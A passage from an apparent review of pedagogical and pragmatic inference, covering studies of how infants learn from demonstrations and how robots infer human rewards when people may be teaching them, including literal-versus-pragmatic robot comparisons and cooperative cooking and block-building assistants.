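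The 4-year-olds whom the experimenter had addressed explored the blocks for longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips than the other 4-year-olds did. Among the others, those who saw a deliberate action did not differ detectably from those who saw an accident. The 3-year-olds did not show this pattern.

In the model, the child knows that the experimenter wants to put the block away and doubts that blickets are magnetic. Placing the block on the paperclips does not help tidy the table, so a literal observer treats the action as noise, either a slip of the hand or an odd decision, and learns only from the fact that the clips stuck. A pragmatic observer can explain the action, because someone who knew that the block was magnetic would have a reason to show it.

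An example with invented numbers shows how this could keep a child trying. Suppose she initially gives a probability of 0.20 to blickets being magnetic. She expects clips to stick nine times in ten if they are, and one time in ten if they are not. When the clips stick, a literal observer's probability rises to 0.69. If she also thinks that a teacher would be ten times as likely to put a magnetic block on the clips as an ordinary one, hers rises to 0.96. Then she tries a blicket herself and nothing sticks. If she assumes that all blickets are alike, her probability falls to 0.71, compared with 0.20 for a literal observer, so she has more reason to try again.

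### Switching on a light with the head

Infants sometimes copy an action that looks awkward. In a 1988 study by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds saw an adult lean forward and switch on a light box with his forehead. A week later most of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király repeated the demonstration in 2002 and found that 69% of infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, but only 21% did when she was holding a blanket around herself. They called this *rational imitation*. An adult whose hands are busy has an obvious reason to use her head, but an adult with free hands must have some other reason, which the infant might want to discover.

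Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, later objected that this account cannot be proved wrong, because both copying and not copying count as evidence that infants expect people to act rationally. They also pointed out that every infant in the 2002 study used a hand at least once, and usually did so first, so the infants who went on to use their heads already knew an easier way.

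They proposed an explanation based on *natural pedagogy*, the theory that eye contact and infant-directed speech lead infants to expect new and relevant knowledge. To test it, they repeated the head-touch experiment with 14-month-olds and varied whether the adult addressed the infant. In one version, she looked at the infant, called the infant's name and made sure the infant was paying attention. In the other, she did not interact with the infant, and started when a second experimenter signalled that the infant was watching. According to Ho and colleagues, infants copied the head touch more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were occupied, but only if she had addressed them.

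In the model, the observer considers three possibilities: the adult has no goal, she wants the light on and prefers to use a hand, or she wants it on and prefers to use her head. If she uses her head while her hands are free, a literal observer thinks she either prefers to use it or made an odd choice. He already thought the preference unlikely, so his belief in it rises only slightly. A pragmatic observer's belief rises further, because an adult who wanted to teach him to turn on the light with his head would choose this demonstration.

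If the demonstrator's hands are occupied, she has to use her head to switch on the light, so doing so indicates only that the light is worth switching on. A pragmatic observer becomes surer of that goal and, if his own hands are free, more inclined to reach it by hand. Addressing the infant can therefore increase copying of the head action when the demonstrator's hands are free and reduce it when they are occupied.

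Other researchers explain the difference between free and occupied hands without appealing to reasoning about goals. Paulus and colleagues argued that infants copy most readily when the adult's movement matches one they can make themselves. An infant who leans forward to touch the lamp usually puts both hands on the table for balance, as the free-handed adult does. When Paulus and colleagues had the adult rest her hands on two balls on the table, infants often copied her even though her hands were occupied. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that those results have other possible explanations.

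Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues suggested in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) that the blanket might distract infants from the head touch. They changed how noticeable the action's surroundings were in the two conditions and found the opposite of what rational imitation predicts.

The original difference also failed to appear in two studies with 63 children, reported in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017). After a delay, 50% of the children in a laboratory and 42% of those at home or in day care performed the action with their heads. They clearly remembered it, but covering the adult's hands made no significant difference. Unlike the adult in the 2002 study, the adults did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think that the blanket was keeping the hands busy. The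 laboratory groups were also small, with 10 and 20 children.

This dispute weakens the case for rational imitation more than the case for pragmatic interpretation. Király and colleagues note that none of the rival accounts predicts that the difference depends on whether the adult addresses the infant. A defender of the distraction account could still argue that infants watch more closely when someone calls their name.

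Infants may also notice whether an adult's hands are free when nobody is addressing the infants. *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds*, a study of infants' brain activity, found that their response to head touches depended on the context even though the adults in the films never made eye contact. This is compatible with the model, because the literal observer also considers which actions were available.

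### Banana peelers and banana healers

The third study tests whether infants hold on more firmly to what they learn when someone addresses them. Hernik and Csibra (2015), in *Infants learn enduring functions of novel tools from action demonstrations*, showed 13.5-month-olds films in which a pair of hands covered a banana with an upturned flower pot, twisted the pot and lifted it off. One pot seemed to peel the banana, and another seemed to turn a peeled banana back into an unpeeled one. After eight films, each infant saw four silent test films that began with the banana already covered. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so an infant who had learned what each pot does should look longer when the wrong banana appears.

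In some versions, the infants heard a familiar voice greet them warmly and offer to show them something. In others, a stranger addressed "ladies and gentlemen" in a flat tone. Hernik and Csibra also made a version in which the banana never changed, and two in which one pot had the opposite of its usual effect just before the tests.

| What the infants had seen | Looked longer at the wrong outcome |
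|---|---|
| Addressed to them, banana changes | 12 of 16 |
| Addressed to them, banana stays the same | 6 of 16 |
| Not addressed to them, first two tests | 12 of 16 |
| Not addressed to them, last two tests | 5 of 16 |
| Addressed to them, then one counterexample | 11 of 16 |
| Not addressed to them, then one counterexample | 4 of 16 |

The infants whom nobody addressed learned what the pots do, but they stopped showing that knowledge after seeing a counterexample. Those who heard the friendly voice still looked longer at the wrong outcome even then. Hernik and Csibra conclude that these infants had stored the function as a lasting property of that kind of tool, which a single counterexample does not overturn.

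In Ho and colleagues' model, the same result depends on how strongly the observer holds the belief, as in the example of the magnetic blocks. A literal observer thinks the pot is probably a banana peeler but soon changes his mind when he sees exceptions. A pragmatic observer is surer from the start, so he can see an exception and still keep the belief. Showing observers many counterexamples could help separate the two explanations, because they should eventually abandon even a very strong belief but might keep general knowledge of the kind Hernik and Csibra describe.

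When the banana never changes, the demonstration gives pragmatic interpretation nothing to strengthen. Under the model, the familiar outcome is even slightly more surprising than the new one, because someone who keeps using the pot seems to expect it to do something, yet the banana stays as it was. Ten of the 16 infants did look longer at the familiar outcome, but the difference in looking times was not significant.

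The evidence on lasting knowledge comes from one laboratory and from groups of 16. Hernik and Csibra repeated their own result in the counterexample experiment, which found a clear difference between the two groups (p = 0.016). But within the group that heard the friendly voice, looking times differed significantly on one test (p = 0.042) and not on another (p = 0.093). It is also puzzling that 13-month-olds would interpret a demonstration pragmatically when Butler and Markman's 3-year-olds apparently did not. The tasks were very different, and the model does not include age, so it cannot explain the discrepancy.

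In *Toddlers Favor Communicatively Presented Information over Statistical Reliability in Learning about Artifacts*, one experimenter greeted a toddler, promised something exciting and pressed a button three times, but it worked only once. Another silently operated a reliable button. The toddlers favoured the first button, even though it was less reliable. They may have reasoned that nobody would go to such trouble to show them a useless button, but the experimenter's excitement may also have made it more attractive.

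### When a robot teaches people

A person who works beside a delivery robot may need to predict when it will drive through mud and when it will go around. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), a simulated robot taught people its preferences by demonstration. The learners knew which features of the map affected the robot's choices, but not how much weight each carried. The robot modelled them as using IRL to infer the weights.

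Suppose that crossing mud is as bad for the robot as taking three extra steps. The robot first shows the learner a two-step detour around some mud, and she concludes that mud is at least as bad as two extra steps. She may now expect it to make a four-step detour on another map, where it would drive straight through. The robot chooses that map for its next demonstration because she will see it cross the mud, contrary to her expectation, and learn that mud is no worse than four extra steps.

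To find such maps, the robot tracks the reward weights that the learner could still believe. It samples some of them, works out which path she would expect under each, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most weights. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a method that compared the robot's path only with paths that start with one different action and then follow the robot's own policy. A learner would have no reason to expect some of these paths, such as one that avoids mud on the way out and crosses it on the way back.

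Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and taught half of them with each method. Everyone learned about a robot in three games and then predicted its best path on six new maps per game, two easy, two medium and two hard. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| | Earlier method | Modelling expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Hard tests | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Both differences were significant, though the second was only barely so (p = 0.048), and the overall difference was not significant. People whose robot modelled their expectations also reported more mental effort, replayed the demonstrations more often and took longer on the tests.

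Each method had two versions, one of which introduced the features gradually. When the robot modelled people's expectations but introduced all the features at once, people got only 75% of the easy tests right. When it introduced the features gradually, they got 91% right, about the same as people taught by the earlier method, although they reported the most mental effort of any group. The lower score therefore seems to have come mainly from showing people surprising demonstrations about all the features at once.

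In theory, all the sets of demonstrations narrowed down the reward weights equally, so an ideal IRL learner would have learned the same thing from any of them. The robot modelled what people believed, but it assumed they would draw every conclusion a demonstration allowed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what people expected. They suggest that a robot should test its learners between demonstrations and adapt the next one to the results.

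## What happens when a robot misjudges whether the person is teaching

Like Lee and colleagues' teaching robot, a robot that learns from people can expect too much of them. If it assumes that people chose their actions to inform it, it may draw the wrong conclusions when a person was only doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) concluded that when a robot doesn't know which kind of person it is watching, it is safer to assume that the person is only doing the task. This is the main objection to building the teaching assumption into robots.

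### A walk beside a lawn

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to find out whether people may walk on some grass. It already knows that the pavement is always fine. The two routes are equally good, and the robot sees a woman take the pavement.

If the grass is off limits, everyone keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

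Suppose each robot starts with a probability of 0.50 that the grass is allowed. After the woman takes the pavement, the literal robot's belief is

(0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 1) = 1/3.

The pragmatic robot thinks a teacher would never take the pavement if the grass were allowed, so its belief falls to 0.

If she was teaching, the literal robot has learned too little, because it should now be certain that the grass is off limits. If she was just walking, the pragmatic robot is wrong to be certain, because her walk is only weak evidence that the grass is off limits.

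The pragmatic robot's mistake is also harder to correct. Suppose the woman crosses the grass the next day. The literal robot's belief that the grass is allowed rises from 1/3 to 1, since nobody in the example walks on forbidden grass. The pragmatic robot's belief stays at zero whatever she does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by the new evidence. A designer can prevent this by assuming that teachers sometimes slip. If the robot assumes a teacher forgets to use the grass one time in 100, its belief falls to about 0.01 instead of zero and can recover later, though until then the robot is still far too confident.

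One way to compare the robots is to score each one's belief that the grass is allowed against the truth, which is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it isn't. The table gives the average squared error, assuming both possibilities are equally likely.

| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 0.00 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0.06 |
| Only walking | Literal | 0.17 |
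| Only walking | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

### Why the ranking holds in other tasks

Milli and Dragan prove that these four pairs come in the same order, apart from possible ties, in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. This includes assistance games, and also tasks in which the payoff is simply the accuracy of the robot's guess. Let H₀ be the person who only does the task and R₀ the literal robot. H₁ is the teacher, who adapts her behaviour to R₀, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot. If U is the average payoff, then

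U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes three lines:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with her.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, because she improved her behaviour with R₀ in mind.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with her.

Lines 1 and 3 require strong assumptions about the robots. Each robot must have an accurate model of the person it was designed for, including how often she makes mistakes, and must use that model optimally. Line 2 requires a much weaker assumption about the human. She can be a mediocre teacher and irrational in many ways, provided that she and a literal robot do no worse together than if she had not tried to teach. She would violate this condition if her detours lost more reward than the robot gained from them.

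The ranking also holds only on average. When the grass is off limits, everyone takes the pavement, so the pragmatic robot is closer to the truth whether or not the person is teaching. With people who aren't teaching, the literal robot is more accurate on average only because it does better when the grass is allowed.

The theorem shows that a literal robot loses less than a pragmatic one when it is wrong about the person. A literal robot does at least as well with someone who teaches as with someone who ignores it. A pragmatic robot can do better than a literal one if the person teaches, but worse if she doesn't. This doesn't mean robots should always be literal, because the theorem ranks a teacher paired with a pragmatic robot highest.

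The choice of robot then depends on what share of people teach. In the lawn example, the pragmatic robot's error is 1/18 lower than the literal robot's with a teacher and 1/12 higher with anyone else, so it is the better choice only if more than 60% of walkers are teaching. The break-even point will be lower in tasks where a pragmatic robot can learn far more from a teacher than a literal one can.

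### The robots and the coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the Do and Show groups' paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated those probabilities after every move, and guessed the most probable function at the end. A random guess would be right one time in eight. Milli and Dragan modelled the two kinds of demonstrator with the settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen in 2018.

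The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the Do group than the literal robot did with the Show group, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the Show group, the people the pragmatic robot was designed for. That difference was not significant, so the data don't establish that a literal robot is better for people who are trying to teach.

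The failure lies in line 1 of the proof. The pragmatic robot was a good response to simulated teachers and outperformed the literal robot on their paths. Ho and colleagues also found that their pragmatic observer assigned more probability to the right answers, but they tested it on simulated paths. The real teachers evidently behaved differently from the simulated ones.

Knowing that someone intends to teach can still be useful, since it slightly improved people's judgements when they watched the same paths. People may understand what teachers do better than the robot does, or they may give that intention less weight.

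The pragmatic robot can go wrong by inferring too much from an omission. In the earlier example, where someone steps onto white instead of an equally good orange tile, a pragmatic observer becomes almost certain that orange is dangerous. That conclusion may be false if the person forgot about orange or thought she had already shown enough. Participants in the Show group had many opportunities to make such omissions, since each had three colours to convey in every round.

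### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the Show group were not really teaching, and compared each person's paths with the task-only model and the teaching model. The task-only model fit 89.7% of the Do group better, while the teaching model fit only 70.0% of the Show group better. The other 30% may have ignored the request to teach, or taught in a way the model doesn't capture.

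They then simulated a group in which 70% of people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the task-only model. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. If the pragmatic robot was right about nearly all the simulated teachers, it must have been right about only two thirds of the others.

People might also switch between teaching and doing the task within one path. In a second model, each move comes from the teaching model with probability α and from the task-only model otherwise. The best single value for the whole Show group was α = 0.5, but even values of 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than either model alone.

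That last result is probably less informative about teaching than it looks. Suppose a person makes a move that has a one-in-a-million chance under one model and a one-in-four chance under the other. Giving the second model a weight of 1% raises the move's probability to about 1 in 400. A little mixing can therefore greatly improve the fit when people make moves that a pure model nearly rules out, whatever their reason for making them.

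When everyone in the simulation had an α of 0.5, the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the α estimated for a real participant, its accuracy again fell to 90%. The estimates tended to form two clusters, so the group average described few individuals well. The literal robot was again unaffected.

Differences between people thus explain only part of the pragmatic robot's poor performance, because with an accuracy of 90% it would still have beaten the literal robot. The real people must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more. Milli and Dragan don't identify these departures, but they regard them as the better reason to prefer a literal robot, because a designer cannot correct for problems that nobody has thought of.

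The settings of the teaching model may be one of these problems. The pragmatic robot used the same settings for everyone, but Ho and colleagues' later fits showed that people differ widely in how much weight they put on being understood. A robot with one fixed weight could therefore misread even a committed teacher. The literal robot has less to get wrong because it doesn't have to estimate how much a person cares about being understood or what she thinks the robot will conclude.

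### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people did not make the robot more accurate. They used the mixture, which predicted the Show group's moves much better than either pure model did.

They explain how this can happen by distinguishing two measures of a model of people. Its *predictive likelihood* is the probability it gives to people's behaviour when their rewards are known, and its *inferential likelihood* is the probability it gives to their true rewards when only their behaviour is known. A robot needs a model with high inferential likelihood, but researchers usually judge models of people by predictive likelihood.

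Their example has two reward functions, here called A and B, three possible behaviours and nine observations. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and the probability that each of two models assigns to it.

| Behaviour | Times seen under A | Times seen under B | Model 1, under A and B | Model 2, under A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 2/3 and 0 | 2/3 and 0 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
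| Third | 0 | 4 | 0 and 2/3 | 0 and 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly. Its predictive likelihood, the product of the probabilities it gives to all nine observations, is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or 0.0033. Model 2 gets B's behaviour backwards, and its likelihood is (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or 0.0008, a quarter of Model 1's.

The first and third behaviours don't affect which model infers better, because under both models the first can only come from A and the third only from B. The comparison therefore depends on the second behaviour, which occurred once under A and twice under B. With equal starting odds, model 1 gives each reward a probability of 1/2 after the second behaviour, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, so its inferential likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better at inference,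 even though it is worse at prediction. The published proof mistakenly has 3 instead of 2 as the last exponent, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion, but the claim is correct.

However, the example depends on the starting odds. B was the true reward in six of the nine cases, but both models start with equal odds for A and B. Model 2's mistake about B's behaviour happens to offset this. If both models started with the correct odds of 1 to 2, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128. In the coloured-tile experiment, each person demonstrated every reward function once, so equal odds were correct. The robot's trouble there must therefore have had another cause.

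Even when the starting odds are right, the model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring rewards, if both models are wrong about people in different ways. Suppose people mostly walk straight ahead, and their occasional turns reveal what they want. One model gets their walking speed exactly right but treats the turns as random, while another gets the speed wrong but correctly matches turns to rewards. The first may predict people's behaviour better overall, yet a robot using it would learn nothing about their rewards. The mixture model may have had a milder form of this problem, if its improved fit came mostly from stray moves that had little to do with the colours.

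Milli and Dragan mention that one could fit a model directly for inference. This is harder because the probability of one reward depends on how well the model explains the behaviour under all the others. The extra work is manageable with eight reward functions, but realistic tasks can have a vast number.

Later theory is more encouraging about improving models of people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that a tiny error in the model can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person who differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then show that under a further condition, the average squared error in the reward weights is at most a constant times the model's average predictive error. Roughly, the condition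 is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla.

This result is consistent with the nine-observation example, because a better predictive model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be, but the actual error can still rise while staying below that limit. In Hong and colleagues' simulations and human data, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward, which supports their optimism. The biases they analyse in detail are short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about what actions do. The findings may differ for teaching, because a teacher's choice depends on all the rewards an observer might confuse with the true one.

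### Inferring whether someone is teaching

A robot can start out unsure whether the person it is watching is teaching. In the lawn example, suppose it begins with a probability of 0.50 that the woman is a teacher. When she takes the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls to 0.20, between the beliefs of the literal and pragmatic robots. The robot can still recover if she crosses the grass the next day. The probability that she is teaching also falls, from 0.50 to 0.40, because a teacher would have taken the grass whenever it was allowed.

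A robot that knows what share of people teach, and takes it into account, does at least as well on average as one that assumes everyone teaches (the pragmatic robot) or that nobody does (the literal robot). When 60% of walkers are teachers, the literal and pragmatic robots both have an average squared error of 0.10, while a robot that takes the 60% into account has an error of 0.08.

Ho and colleagues simulated an uncertain observer. In the coloured-tile experiment, its final belief in the true reward function was 0.23 higher after Show paths than after Do paths. In the jumper-tile experiment, its belief in the right kind of jumper was 0.09 higher after Show paths, compared with 0.08 for the literal observer and 0.11 for the pragmatic one.

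A larger difference doesn't make an observer better, because it can come from doing badly with Do paths. The payoff ranking implies that a pragmatic robot's results should depend on whether people teach at least as much as a literal robot's do. Testing whether the uncertain observer solves the problem would require comparing its accuracy with the literal observer's on the same paths.

The uncertain observer also had limited success at recognising teachers, so such a robot will often be unsure whether a person is teaching after seeing a single path. It could do better by combining several demonstrations from the same person, since people who teach in one round probably teach in the next.

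Milli and Dragan plot the accuracy of a mixture robot that assumes the same α for everyone. Its failure is evidence against using one average model for a mixed population. They take it as evidence that estimating how much each person teaches makes no difference, but they had already found that α varied a great deal between people, so a robot that learned each person's value over several rounds might still do better.

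People seem to be fairly good at recognising communication from movement alone. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, showed participants a moving dot that stood for a person walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. Participants gave higher ratings to paths that strayed further from the shortest route (r = 0.80) and to paths the walker repeated more often. When the surroundings offered a practical reason for the same movements, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7, so participants were considering what else could explain the path as well as its shape.

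Royka and colleagues found the same pattern in other studies with videos of hand movements, including among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon. Their findings suggest that a robot could treat the loops and repeated steps of the Show group as signs of teaching. But a demonstration is harder to recognise than a wave or a nod, because the demonstrator is also doing the task.

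Sometimes a person's path doesn't show whether they are teaching. If the grass is off limits, a teacher and an ordinary walker both take the pavement. The two robots interpret this choice differently, and they can't determine from the path alone which interpretation is right. They would need other evidence, such as a glance in their direction or an answer to a question.

A robot could also learn from how its earlier guesses turned out. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) sets up a test of this with spoken instructions instead of demonstrations. A builder assembles blocks for two partners. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the context supplies it, while Literal Lisa sometimes leaves one out even when the obvious guess is wrong. Because the builder gets feedback, a good one should gradually trust its guesses about Lisa's incomplete instructions less and ask her more questions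 than it asks Pia. A similar test with demonstrations would let a robot interact repeatedly with one person, which the coloured-tile data did not allow.

### One small grid, and other kinds of error

The robot results come from a single grid with eight reward functions and about 60 people. These people never saw what a robot concluded from their paths, so they couldn't adjust to it. Accuracy is also scored strictly, so a robot that is wrong about one colour scores the same as one that is wrong about all three, although the first would probably lose fewer points crossing a new grid. The test covers only one model of teaching with one group of settings, so it is good evidence that this pragmatic robot is fragile but weaker evidence about others.

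The theorem applies to far more tasks, but it compares only two ways of being wrong, so it doesn't make the literal assumption safe in general. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew what kind of irrationality a person had with robots that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption distorted the inferred rewards much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward nearby because she doesn't see a better one further off. A robot that assumes she can see both will conclude that the better reward is worth little more to her.

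The teacher and the short-sighted person both depart from the literal robot's model, but the teacher does so to help an observer like that robot, as line 2 of the proof requires. The short-sighted person's departures don't have this purpose, so the theorem gives no reason to ignore short-sightedness.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) applies the same strategy of choosing the safer error when a robot is unsure which options a person had. If a shopper could not judge the cheaper of two products on its merits, a robot that doesn't realise this may conclude that she likes flashy packaging. Some of these mistakes do much more harm than others, so the paper suggests that the robot should lean towards the less harmful ones.

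Milli and Dragan conclude that designers might do better to make robots easier to teach than to make them more sophisticated interpreters. A simple robot has this advantage if people can predict what it will learn from them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac disagree, and argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over its behavior even when its model of them is inaccurate.

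## Robots built to read actions as signals: cooking, goal-learning and block-building

The robots in Milli and Dragan's test only watched recorded paths. A robot that works alongside someone acts on its guesses while the person is still acting, so a designer has to plan the person's teaching and the robot's interpretation together. Researchers have tried this with a robot that helps to cook a meal, with artificial teachers and learners that stack blocks, and with a robot that finishes a shape a person has begun. Nearly all of the tests used programs in place of humans.

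### Soup or salad

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistance game in which a human and a robot cook together. The human knows which recipe she wants but does not tell the robot. Both recipes need toasted bread. Soup also needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. They score only if they finish the recipe she wants.

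The difficulty is circular. Whether she should chop spinach depends on what the robot will conclude from it. What the robot should conclude depends on how likely she is to chop spinach under each recipe, and that depends on whether she should. Fisac and colleagues write the two halves of the problem as

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) / T)

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

Here θ is the recipe, b is the robot's belief about it, and a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions. The human sees the robot's action before choosing hers. Q is the total reward the team can expect from then on, including the effect of whatever the robot does with its new belief b′. The two formulas therefore depend on each other, and a solution is a set of values that satisfies both. The planner finds one by working backwards. On the last turn, a new belief can't change anything, so Q is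 just the reward. The planner then uses those values to solve the turn before, and so on.

In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it infers that she wants soup and helps her finish it. A literal robot sees the same actions but gets the recipe wrong. It assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, in which case she could want salad and leave the spinach to the robot.

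The table gives the success rates for four recipes when the robot starts with equal belief in each.

| Temperature of the human's choices | Task-only human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 (no errors) | 71% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the success rate more than doubles. When her choices are very noisy, both pairs succeed less than a third of the time. But the comparison changes both players at once, so it cannot show how much the robot's interpretation contributes. The two formulas can also have several solutions, like the natural and reversed codes in the staples game. Fisac and colleagues leave open how a robot should choose between them.

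### Planning without listing every rule

Exact solutions took too much computation for all but tiny kitchens until *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed one of the main sources of this computation. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. In the coordinator's version of an assistance game, each update must search every rule the human might follow, and with three actions and six recipes there are already 729 rules.

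Malik and colleagues start instead from a complete plan for the robot, such as "make meat now; if she makes bread, make bread next; if she makes tomatoes, make tomatoes". Given that plan, a human who knows her recipe can work out where each of her actions will lead. The planner does this calculation once per recipe and fills in the action she would choose. It can skip the other rules and still find the best plan, which cuts the time and memory for each update by a factor of roughly the number of rules.

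The new update also removes the assumption that she never makes mistakes. The planner can model her as choosing actions with any probabilities that depend on the actions' values, including those given by the softmax rule.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients add more computation than extra recipes, because the robot's plan must provide for everything the human might do. Two ingredients give each player three actions, which makes 81 possible plans for two turns. Three ingredients make 1,024. A third turn would raise these numbers to 1.6 million and 4 trillion if the planner discarded no plans along the way. Malik and colleagues used approximate methods for larger games, with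 up to seven ingredients.

### How much of the gain comes from the robot

Faster planning made it possible to study the players' behavior. Suppose a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A human who ignores the robot is equally likely to make any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and equally likely to make meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. If she makes bread, a literal robot's belief that she wants a sandwich rises only from 0.50 to 0.60.

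In the cooperative solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. When she does nothing, the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have made tomatoes for soup. If each player has two turns, they can still make the sandwich after she skips one, since it takes three portions and they have time to make four.

Malik and colleagues then paired four robots with four simulated humans in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe.

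| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects errors | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, makes errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Ignores the robot, makes no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Ignores the robot, makes errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

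Most of the gain comes from the human. One of the literal robots does as well with a teacher as the pragmatic robots do, and no robot does well with a noisy human who ignores it. The best robot for that noisy human is the literal one that expects errors, as Milli and Dragan's ranking of pairs predicts. According to the same ranking, no robot can really beat the matching literal robot when the human ignores it and makes no errors, so the difference between 0.74 and 0.70 in the third row is presumably due to chance.

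These results raise the question of whether real people would teach the robot. Malik and colleagues ran what they call a very preliminary study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked on a screen with a pragmatic robot and a literal one. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful when there were five recipes, but its overall advantage was not significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which robot was built to treat their actions as teaching, so the study cannot show that people teach without prompting. However, many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots.

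*Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), a larger study that made no mention of teaching, paired 160 people for games in which one player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to one room, and the other could move a block or pass. When the first player opened with a useful move, it tended to rule out more of the 48 possible goals than a randomly chosen useful move would have (p = 0.002). For example, carrying a blue block straight to its room fits six goals, while lifting a green block off a blue one can fit twelve. This is some evidence that people signal to a helper without being asked. But nobody played without a helper, and people might start with the more direct move even with no one to signal to. The helpers were cautious and passed on more than 40% of their first turns, although the first player's opening move was often informative.

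### An assistant trained on a model of real players

The cooking robots plan for a human who follows the softmax rule or makes no errors. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found that such models of people can produce poor assistants. They built a simplified version of the game Minecraft in which a person sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant has to infer it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no planner could keep a separate probability for each.

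They therefore gave up on solving for both players together, and instead chose a model of the human first and trained an assistant to respond to it. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible futures.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human. Two assumed that people maximise reward, one of them with noise much like the softmax rule. These two models, building alone, finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. They also produced the worst assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues preferred a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. An expert human had helped in half of those games, so the model could learn any habits people have when they know a helper is watching.

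Sixteen new participants then built houses with the resulting assistant. It significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

### Artificial teachers and artificial learners

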